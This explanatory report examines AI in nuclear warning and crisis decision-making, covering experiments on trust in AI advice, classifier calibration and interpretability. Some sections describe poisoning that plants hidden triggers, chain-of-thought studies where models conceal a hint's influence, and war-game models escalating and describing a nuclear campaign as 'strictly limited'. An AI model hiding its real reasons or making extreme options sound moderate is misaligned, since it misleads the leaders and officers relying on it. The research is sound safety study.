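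Cadets paid more attention to an adviser's testing than to whether it was human. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Considering testing is sensible, but it did not help in the experiment because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described. An officer who trusts a system because it passed its tests depends on those tests being good, which is hard to ensure for nuclear warning.

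### Israeli soldiers and proposed strikes

The best evidence for algorithm aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. The researchers closely replicated an AI system that armed forces use to help choose targets, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

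*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

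Removing the gap is an improvement only if the AI and the officers are equally reliable. If the AI is less reliable, participants were right to be more wary of it, and an explanation that made them less wary would do harm. But the abstract reports that explanations led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully, which is a better sign than approval alone.

These results are hard to reconcile with the anonymous Israeli officers' accounts of approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of such quick checks "likely incorrect". They cite later reporting that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

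Both the experiment and the officers' accounts could still be accurate. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said the list was very long and most of the people on it were of low importance, which would discourage careful checking. An experiment with a few proposed strikes does not create that workload. Soldiers can also be wary of each AI target and still approve more strikes in total. In Shereshevsky's example, a human process finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI produces 50 a day. Officers half as likely to approve an AI target as one found by people would still approve about 90 times as many AI targets.

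### Advice that made no difference

An Australian experiment found neither too much trust in AI advice nor too little. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. Each watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, through the sights of a remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of image-recognition software, and others had none.

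The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision, even though there was plenty of room for correct labels to help. In one series of clips, the approaching person held either a rifle or a camera. The published model implies that, with clear footage, trainees shot about 93 per cent of the time when the person held a rifle and about 71 per cent of the time when the person held a camera.

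The trainees may have ignored the labels altogether because the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong. People also tend to trust what they see for themselves. But with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a nuclear crisis simulation at the European Leadership Network, a policy organisation. Participants included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group went through the same crisis three times: first without disruptive technologies, then with AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and finally with added warnings about possible bias.

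Participants tended to accept the AI's output when it agreed with what their group already thought and set it aside when it did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. This would explain how the same people could show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. But this was a workshop, not a controlled experiment, and groups could learn from one round to the next. Much of the report concerns what participants thought real leaders would do, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

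In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about how far they would trust various imaginary AI systems in strategic decisions. The officers preferred systems with non-lethal purposes, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. This suggests that they would not trust a system just because it is called AI. But the survey measured only what officers said they would trust, and Skitka's experiment with students showed how poorly such opinions can predict behaviour.

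### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | What the AI offered | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean crisis, 113 people | A high estimate of risk and advice to strike | No advice | Over three times as many launches, unless the AI had failed earlier |
| Aircraft, 9,000 adults | "Friendly" or "enemy" | Human adviser; people with more or less knowledge of AI | Most reliance among people who knew a little about AI |
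| Aircraft, 236 cadets | The same | 702 members of the public | Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often |
| Proposed strikes, 2,015 Israeli personnel | Information supporting a strike | Human intelligence officers | Less approval for the AI, until participants got more detail |
| Video clips, 81 Australian trainees | Labels on people and objects | No labels | No significant effect |

Tao's result and the Israeli one may be compatible, even though they appear to conflict more than any others. Tao compared AI advice with no advice, while the Israeli team compared it with a human officer's advice. If 10 per cent of people would strike without advice, 30 per cent on an AI's advice and 40 per cent on a human officer's, Tao's comparison would show the AI tripling the number of strikes (automation bias), while the Israeli team's would show the same people trusting the AI less than the officer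 (algorithm aversion).

Critics of the launch-control pledges argue that leaders will accept whatever a machine tells them. They need evidence that people often act on an AI's mistakes, and Tao provides some. Evidence that people trust human officers even more doesn't refute the critics' argument, but it suggests that a command relying on human analysts would have a similar problem whenever the analysts were wrong.

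The AI's track record probably explains much of the remaining difference. In Tao's experiment, deference was greatest among participants who had watched the AI succeed four times in a row, and it disappeared when participants had seen one failure. The Australian trainees, who had been warned about errors, ignored the labels. Only Tao's experiment varied the record participants saw, so comparisons with the others are weaker. But the pattern fits the older laboratory finding that people check dependable machines less.

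Higher stakes do not reliably make people cautious about AI. The Israeli soldiers were most averse to AI when a strike threatened many civilians, yet AI advice had its largest effect in an imaginary nuclear crisis. One difference is that an officer who turns down a proposed strike may let a target escape, while a president who ignores a true nuclear warning could lose cities. Fear of that loss could make people act on an AI's warning even if they don't much trust it. In all these studies, though, the participants knew that nobody would die.

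Time pressure is a weak explanation for why people follow the advice. Tao's participants had about four seconds for each of their 25 indicators. Horowitz and Kahn's participants, who identified aircraft, had two or three seconds for each of the three features they had to check, and most still kept their own answers. They changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the time limit may not have been the reason.

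Expertise seems to reduce deference to AI, since the military participants generally deferred less than Tao's mostly inexperienced ones. But the military participants had different tasks, and two of their three groups were still students. Skill at the task may matter more than knowledge of AI. A cadet who can recognise the aircraft can check the AI's advice. A warning officer needs a similar way to check it, such as a display of the original sensor data.

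### When the AI correctly reports a false alarm

Distrust of the AI led to fewer strikes in the Israeli experiment and would have prevented a nuclear launch in Tao's. But distrust is dangerous when the AI correctly advises restraint.

Suppose a satellite wrongly shows incoming missiles, and an AI correctly identifies the pattern as sunlight on clouds. If officers without AI would wrongly confirm five of every 100 false alarms, an AI that recognised all 100 as false could in principle prevent all five mistakes. If officers ignored the AI in half the cases where it disagreed with them, they would still make two or three of those mistakes.

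None of these experiments isolated this situation. The closest case was an AI that labels an aircraft "friendly", but Kahn and colleagues combined such cases with those in which the AI advised "enemy". The participants in the European simulation thought that leaders would worry more about missing a real attack than about overreacting to a false alarm. If they are right, leaders would be least likely to believe an AI's reassurance in a tense crisis, when it would be most valuable.

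People can also trust reassurance too much. One participant in the simulation worried that a low estimate of the chance of war might tempt leaders to take bigger risks. If an AI wrongly classified a real attack as a false alarm, a country could lose its silo-based missiles, though with submarines still at sea it could usually recover from this more easily than from launching in response to a false alarm.

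Training should therefore include more than one kind of failure. Tao's participants saw the AI exaggerate a danger, which is good preparation for a false alarm but might also teach them to ignore the AI. Officers would also need exercises in which the AI misses an attack and exercises in which it correctly contradicts their suspicions.

### Warning officers and leaders

No published experiment has tested current missile-warning officers or national leaders using real warning systems under real deadlines. The cadets and trainees had not yet begun their careers as officers. The Israeli personnel judged conventional strikes, and the war college officers gave opinions about hypothetical systems. Tao tested a nuclear decision, but mostly on people with no relevant experience.

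Most of these experiments also tested people alone. A real warning would reach several command posts and a conference call, where one officer's doubts might prevent a mistake, or a confident colleague might silence that officer. None of the participants had worked with the AI for months or learned from experience what errors it usually made.

A more useful experiment would give some officers no assessment, some an assessment from a human analyst and some the same assessment from an AI. Some assessments would be right and others wrong, and some would raise an alarm while others dismissed one. This would distinguish trust in machines from trust in advice generally, and justified caution from aversion. Warning centres could run the experiment during their regular exercises. Presidents would be harder to test because there is only one at a time, so former leaders and senior advisers would probably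 have to stand in for them.

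## What operators can see of a machine-learning warning

An AI's missile alert draws on evidence from several sensors, which a machine-learning program combines by a method that nobody wrote down. A missile-warning officer therefore can't check the alert by looking at one picture, as the West Point cadets could. How much the officer can find out in a few minutes depends mostly on what engineers prepared beforehand.

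### "Missile launch, 94%"

When a warning comes from rule-based software rather than a machine-learning model, an officer can look up the rule, see which readings crossed its limits and consider what else might have produced them.

A *classifier* is a program that sorts inputs into categories, here "launch" and "no launch". A typical learned classifier multiplies the sensor readings by numbers set during training, combines the results and repeats this through many layers. An engineer can print out every number and still not know why the score came to 94. A small classifier with three inputs is about as easy to read as a rule, but the largest language models, as Saltini notes, contain billions or trillions of these numbers.

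To judge the alert, the officer would need to know:

- Which sensors the score depends on. If one satellite accounts for nearly all of it, the officer has only one report, however many sensors feed the program.
- Whether the input resembles the examples that engineers used in training.
- Whether the 94 per cent is calibrated, meaning that about 94 of every 100 alerts with this score turn out to be launches.
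- What else could produce the signal, such as sunlight on clouds or a large fire. A real launch might also be a satellite on its way to orbit, so a 94 per cent chance of a launch is not a 94 per cent chance of an attack.

Operators can find out which sensors an alert depends on without understanding the program. Engineers can set the program up to recalculate the score with each sensor left out. If the score falls to 12 per cent without satellite A but stays at 93 per cent without satellite B, the alert depends on satellite A. If both satellites pick up the same reflection, however, leaving out either one may change nothing, so the program would also need to try leaving out combinations of sensors. Ten sensors have only 1,024 combinations, which a computer could probably get through in seconds. Engineers would also have to train the program to cope with missing sensors, or the recalculated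 scores would mean little.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to explain the behaviour of language models. In one case, a Google model called Gemma was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two quantities that were not a maximum and a minimum. The researchers identified these names as a cause of the error without looking inside the model. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

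### Calibrated in testing, overconfident in service

A program can pass a calibration test and still give badly wrong scores on new kinds of input. In a hypothetical case, engineers test a classifier thoroughly, and then a kind of reflection that was not in their data starts to appear.

| | Alerts scored at 94% | Real launches | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |
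| First year in service, familiar events | 80 | 75 | 94% |
| First year in service, new reflections | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| First year in service, all events | 100 | 77 | 77% |

The officer sees 94 per cent every time. Someone who reviewed the whole year would notice that the program was overconfident, but couldn't tell from the average of 77 per cent how useless the score was for the new reflections.

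The program can become more confident when it meets a signal unlike any in its training data. Suppose a very simple classifier uses only brightness, *b*, and calculates the chance of a launch as 1 / (1 + *e*^(5 − *b*)). In its training data, reflections from clouds had a brightness of about 3 and missiles about 7 or 8. A signal of 7.75 gets a score of 94 per cent. A freak reflection with a brightness of 12 gets 99.9 per cent, although no missile in the training data was that bright. The formula treats extra brightness as extra evidence of a missile, and it has no output for a signal that resembles neither group.

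Engineers can add a separate check that flags inputs far from anything in the training data. In this example, they could flag any brightness above 10. Defining "far" is much harder for an image with thousands of pixels. Operators also can't tell from a flag whether the alarm is false, because an enemy's new missile might look as unfamiliar as a new kind of reflection.

Calibration can fail on familiar events too, if launches are rarer in service than in testing. If half the test events were launches, a score of 94 per cent means the evidence favours a launch by about 16 to 1. If only one event in 1,000 is a launch in service, the same evidence makes the chance of a launch about 1.5 per cent. Engineers can correct for this when they know how common launches are. Nobody knows how common nuclear attacks are, so a score for "attack" would depend partly on a guess about that rate.

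### Training on attacks that never happened

Engineers have no recordings of a nuclear attack, so they have to simulate attacks to train a program to recognise one. The program may then learn to recognise quirks of the simulation. For example, if the simulated attacks have slightly cleaner background noise than the real sensor data from ordinary days, the program could tell the two apart by the noise alone. It would also do perfectly in tests if the engineers made the test attacks with the same simulator, but it might miss a real attack, which would arrive with ordinary noise.

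The same program could be very confident about a false alarm like that of November 1979, when a test scenario got into NORAD's live displays, because a simulated attack would match its training data better than a real one. Testing the program on a simulator built by a second team would help, although both teams might share the same mistaken ideas about how an enemy would attack.

An adversary could also tamper with the program. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes two general methods, corrupting the training data so that the program learns a hidden mistake and altering the inputs it receives in service. A hidden mistake is hard to find by testing because it may appear only when the program receives a signal the adversary chose. People can fool older sensors and rules too, but an engineer can read a rule and look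 for loopholes. The memo recommends staging mock attacks on such systems and testing them with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

### How often language models guess

Unlike a missile detector, a language model that summarises the evidence for an officer can explain its output in words. It may be more likely to have a place in strategic warning, where much of the evidence is text. It would be safer if it gave no answer when it could not give a reliable one.

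The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions that they must answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines the *hallucination rate* as how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

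So powerful models can avoid frequent guessing, but they may then answer fewer questions correctly. Argon answered 48 per cent of the questions correctly, got about 2 per cent wrong and left half unanswered. Carbon answered 58 per cent correctly and got nearly 5 per cent wrong. A nuclear command should probably prefer Argon's behaviour, although busy officers may not like a system that so often gives no answer.

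The models might perform better in a warning centre than in these tests, because they would have intelligence reports to consult. But the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 also had intelligence to draw on.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An officer who reads it may think it shows how the model reached its conclusion. To test whether it does, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

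Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried this on 12 models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The worst model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7 per cent of cases, and the best model's in 89.9 per cent. The average was only 53.9 per cent for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. An officer in a warning centre might accidentally give such a hint, for example by mentioning that the commander expects an attack. The model might then list only sensor readings as its reasons, much as GPT-3.5 did in the North Korean simulation.

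Young also searched for keywords and found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young suspects that the models suppress the admission. The final answers may also omit it because they are shorter and leave out many things. Either way, officers who see only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

The exact percentages are uncertain. In earlier work by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge other researchers' warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They argue that a faithful explanation must include every important cause of the answer, and that each step must affect the result. One of their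 examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers who examined the model's inner workings found that it partly relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when they asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

An officer can quickly catch some unreliable answers by asking the model in one session whether the data show an attack and in another whether they show a false alarm. If the model answers yes both times, the officer should disregard it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of reliability, because the model could be wrong in both sessions.

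Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the company's models. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but found this difficult and now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though these are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

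Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. They asked an AI system to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually included references to both the changed feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The same tools had helped in earlier experiments, in which researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model. The result might be different if human experts made the predictions.

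Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most of the individual units, or neurons, in even very large models. His evidence includes an image-recognition model in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense until ordinary design improvements, which did not change the model's size or training data, raised the share to at least 99 per cent. This counts against Saltini's view that models become less transparent as they perform better. It is also encouraging for missile warning, because a program that looks for missiles in satellite images is more like an image model than a chatbot. But an engineer who knew what every neuron responds to might still not know whether a particular bright spot is a missile.

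### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps people tell good advice from bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

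Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had better results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which people looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced misplaced trust when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. This fits the older finding that people skip checks that take a lot of effort. It may also be partly why explanations made the Israeli soldiers more thoughtful about proposed strikes, though that experiment was not designed to test the idea.

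For the imagined alert, a sentence such as "the plume matches a known missile" would only give the officer a second claim to trust. If the system marked the bright spot on the original satellite image, the officer could look at it, and showing a recording of sunlight on clouds beside it would make the two easier to compare.

Another approach is to slow people down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people AI advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a command that chose software based on what officers liked might well choose a design that was less effective at preventing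 overreliance.

Committing to an answer first can also make people too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's reading were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a judgement did not make them slower overall. In a warning centre, this stubbornness would be dangerous if an officer wrongly concluded that an attack was under way and the AI correctly reported a false alarm.

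Jovchevski and colleagues propose two further ways to keep users from accepting a recommendation too easily. A "reflection machine" prompts users to think through their reasons, and a "defeater" gives them a reason to doubt the recommendation. A defeater for the imagined alert could be a note that the sun is nearly in line with the satellite. They argue for these tools on philosophical grounds. A warning that appeared with every alert would soon be as easy to ignore as the word "Verify" on Skitka's screens.

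Some of these aids could work within the minutes available. The times here are rough estimates:

| Aid | Time needed during an alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating the score without some sensors | Seconds | Shows what the score depends on, not whether it is right |
| Flag for unfamiliar data | Seconds | Does not show whether the alarm is false |
| Officer's own judgement before seeing the score | About 30 seconds | Can make the officer reject correct advice |
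| Prepared list of innocent causes | A minute or two | Omits causes that nobody has thought of |
| Language model's written reasons | Seconds to produce, longer to check | May leave out what really influenced the answer |
| Study of the program's inner workings | Probably days or longer | Comes too late for the decision |

Thirty seconds is about 4 per cent of the 13 minutes between radar confirmation and the last moment to save the silo-based missiles. A command could avoid even that delay by having one officer read the sensor data without seeing the AI's score while another officer works with it. If the two disagreed, the conference would be told before anyone briefed the president. This would work only if the first officer had enough raw data to form a judgement and the software had not already filtered out the important part.

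The table omits calibration because nobody can establish it during an alarm. Engineers have to measure it beforehand, separately for each kind of event, and keep measuring it as the sensors and the world change.

### Radars and generals are opaque too

Defenders of AI can reply that people in nuclear warning have always depended on things they cannot inspect. Few radar operators could explain the software that processes their signals, and no president can directly observe a general's reasoning. People's accounts of their own reasoning are also unreliable. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

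The reply is right that inspection is too strict a standard. An officer can reasonably trust a radar without understanding it if the radar has a good record in similar conditions and engineers know when it fails. Learned classifiers could build such a record on ordinary rocket launches, but neither they nor generals can build one on nuclear attacks.

Experts can predict and explain the mistakes of radars and older satellite systems better than those of learned classifiers. Forden and colleagues, for example, could trace the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to its probable cause, and a second viewing angle offered protection against a repeat. When a large learned classifier makes a mistake, engineers can retrain it on that example, but they may not know which similar mistakes remain. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that organisations avoid using AI in many safety-critical settings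 because they cannot fully limit its behaviour and even a few mistakes could do great harm.

A general can be as hard to predict as an AI model, but a president can ask several advisers with different training and experience. Their mistakes will overlap somewhat, since they may have read the same intelligence. Copies of one AI model are likely to share many more of their mistakes, so asking the model at three command centres would add little to asking it once. Advisers also change slowly enough for colleagues to learn their habits, whereas a software update can change a model's errors overnight, so officers may have years of experience with a version that is no longer in use.

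## How recommended options shape the choice

A president who believes an attack warning still has to choose a response, usually from a list that other people have prepared. AI could help write that list, and the Lima pledge would allow it. Surveys suggest that changing the list can change what people choose, even when they are free to reject every strike on it.

### Writing the list

The National Security Archive (2020) describes a 1974 directive that had American commanders develop a range of attacks, from limited to major. The Department of Defense says the president's briefing in a crisis covers how likely nuclear weapons are to achieve the country's objectives, and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications of using them.

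If the president wanted a plan not in the black book, AI could draft one in minutes. Planners would then have only minutes to check it, whereas they have months to check anything AI adds to the prepared options.

AI could change a list by:

- including an extreme option, which makes the others look moderate
- omitting an option, such as waiting to see whether anything lands
- ranking the options, so that a president with six minutes considers only the first
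- describing them selectively, for example by calling a strike "limited" without saying how many people it would kill

Human planners can also shape the choice through the options they present, deliberately or not. Ranking is a particular worry with AI because laboratory studies suggest that people cope worst with a machine's failure when it has been making their choices for them. Researchers have used surveys to study how adding, omitting or rewording nuclear options affects people's choices.

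### The "better bomb"

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults online in September and October 2024. Participants read a fictional news story about a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. They could continue the war or end it by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would save American troops. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in Group A's story and two million in Group B's. Later, both groups heard that the military had revised its plan and chose again between the ground war and either bomb.

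| | Chose a nuclear strike at first | Chose a nuclear strike when both bombs were on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, first offered the 100,000-death bomb | 31.6% | 32.2% (28.2% the smaller bomb, 4.0% the larger) |
| Group B, first offered the two-million-death bomb | 27.6% | 40.0% (34.9% the smaller bomb, 5.1% the larger) |

The study tested for a decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes another look better, only in Group A. Adding the deadlier bomb barely changed that group's support for a strike. Some people moved from the ground war to the smaller bomb, but about as many moved away from nuclear weapons altogether. These results give little support to the explanation in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, which covered the study in 2025 before its publication and attributed its results to the decoy effect.

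The large change was in Group B, where 169 people who had preferred the ground war to a strike killing two million switched to a strike killing 100,000. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Slovic and colleagues call this comparative evaluation, because people judged the smaller strike against the larger one rather than on its own.

Some of the switching in Group B was consistent, since a person can refuse to kill two million people and still be willing to kill 100,000. Group A shows how common this view was, as 31.6 per cent accepted the smaller bomb when it was the only one offered. This view accounts for about four of the 12 percentage points by which support rose in Group B.

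The other eight points are harder to justify. By the second question, both groups had the same three options with the same death tolls, yet 40.0 per cent of Group B chose a strike, compared with 32.2 per cent of Group A. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so Group B probably chose strikes more often because it had considered the deadlier bomb first. A briefing that opened with the largest strike might therefore make a president more willing to order a smaller one.

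The forecast of American losses mattered even more. When the story gave no figure for future losses, 13.8 per cent of Group A chose the bomb. The share was just over 20 per cent with a forecast of 100 American deaths and 50 per cent with a forecast of 40,000. The version without a figure ran a month later and emphasised political opposition to the war, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, an AI that forecast casualties would supply the kind of number that influenced these people's choices.

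The participants were not presidents, and they were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first in a war their country was winning. A president who thought missiles were on the way would face a very different choice. Post, Slovic and McDermott argue in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* that experts are subject to the same biases. Their opinion carries some weight because Post used to advise on nuclear strikes at Strategic Command, but the Iran survey did not test it. Angry people tend to take more risks, and in a separate military sample, 89 per cent said they would feel high levels of anger after a major escalation against the United States, while only 29 per cent said the same of fear.

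### Leaving out "don't launch"

A president can always decline to launch, but advisers may not say so. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, tested the effect of adding an explicit "don't launch" option to a list of strikes. More people then chose not to launch, and according to Scientific American, some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner thinks people in a crisis may lack the presence of mind to ask for something that isn't on the list.

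This result is more directly relevant to a missing option than anything in the Iran survey, but Scientific American gives no figures for it. In January, Slovic's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (2026) still listed the study as a manuscript.

Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt have also used a virtual-reality simulation to put people in the president's position. IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* describes a version in which the player has 15 minutes to respond to incoming missiles and chooses among strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people. Among those options, a strike that would kill 5 million people is the moderate choice.

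Software could easily put "wait" or "don't launch" at the top of every list of options, or leave them out if its designers asked only for ways to achieve a military objective.

### Language models as leaders

Researchers began testing language models in simulated international crises well before the current generation of models. In 2024, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

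In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much longer simulation with three newer models, all of which now have successors. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

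Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, so it took a side 14 times. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

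Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other.

None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents backed down after nuclear threats or strikes only 25 per cent of the time.

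GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six turns as leader in open-ended games, and in all eight of its turns in games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have made it seem far more cautious than it was under a deadline.

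Payne's instructions probably encouraged some of the aggression. They described one leader as unpredictable, and Gemini later called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". In one scenario, Payne told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. Every game also ended with a winner, which gave the models a reason not to concede. The rates of nuclear use therefore describe these models in these games and don't estimate what an AI would do in a real crisis.

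### From playing a leader to advising one

A model that plays a leader has to pick one action, usually in order to win. An adviser might instead offer five options, explain the risks of each and leave the choice to someone else. The same model could choose aggressively as a player and still write a balanced list for a planner, or play cautiously and write a list of only strikes.

The models Payne tested could choose from eight concessions and did not choose any. This doesn't show that they would leave concessions off a list of options for a president, but it is a good reason to check. Tao's nuclear-crisis thesis, in which people followed an AI's advice to strike, comes closer to the adviser's role, though it tested only a single recommendation.

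The models' written reasoning may be more relevant to advice than their moves. When GPT-5.2 chose its expanded nuclear campaign, it described the plan as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A president who read that description might not realise that the plan meant multiple nuclear strikes with a serious risk of all-out war. A model that used such language in a briefing could make an extreme option sound moderate without changing the option's place on the list.

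### Options within seconds

The US military is already building software to produce options for conventional operations. In 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI programs that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. It does not mention nuclear weapons or Strategic Command, so the tool appears to be only for conventional operations.

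The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This assurance resembles the one in the nuclear pledges, and it leaves open how a commander would learn about options the software had considered and dropped. A Defense Department intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

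The Army's research tool COA-GPT, which helps plan battles, gives people more influence before the options appear. Officers can sketch on a shared map to show the software what they want, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. This should reduce misunderstandings, but it may also steer the software towards the plan the officers already had in mind.

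### The case for AI advice

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that AI could help leaders find ways to stop a war from escalating. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, agrees that a computer must never decide to use nuclear weapons. He wants planners to use models of Chinese leaders and forces to estimate how China would respond to each American option, and to treat those estimates as one input among several.

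Peters imagines a model assessing a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base. The model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. A commander who had thought of the attack as safely conventional would now see a 12 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the estimate were accurate, it could be a very good reason to choose another option.

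AI might also suggest options that a human staff would miss or avoid mentioning. The Belfer Center published an argument that AI agents could reduce groupthink and the tendency to tell superiors what they want to hear. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* concludes that smaller staffs generate better options more quickly than large traditional ones, though the Pentagon's AI office, which runs Agent Network, paid for the study.

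Critics of AI advice should take this case seriously. Military planners wrote the existing list, so it is hardly neutral, and Weiner's research suggests that even a simple addition could prevent some launches. The case is strongest for peacetime planning, when people have time to reject bad suggestions.

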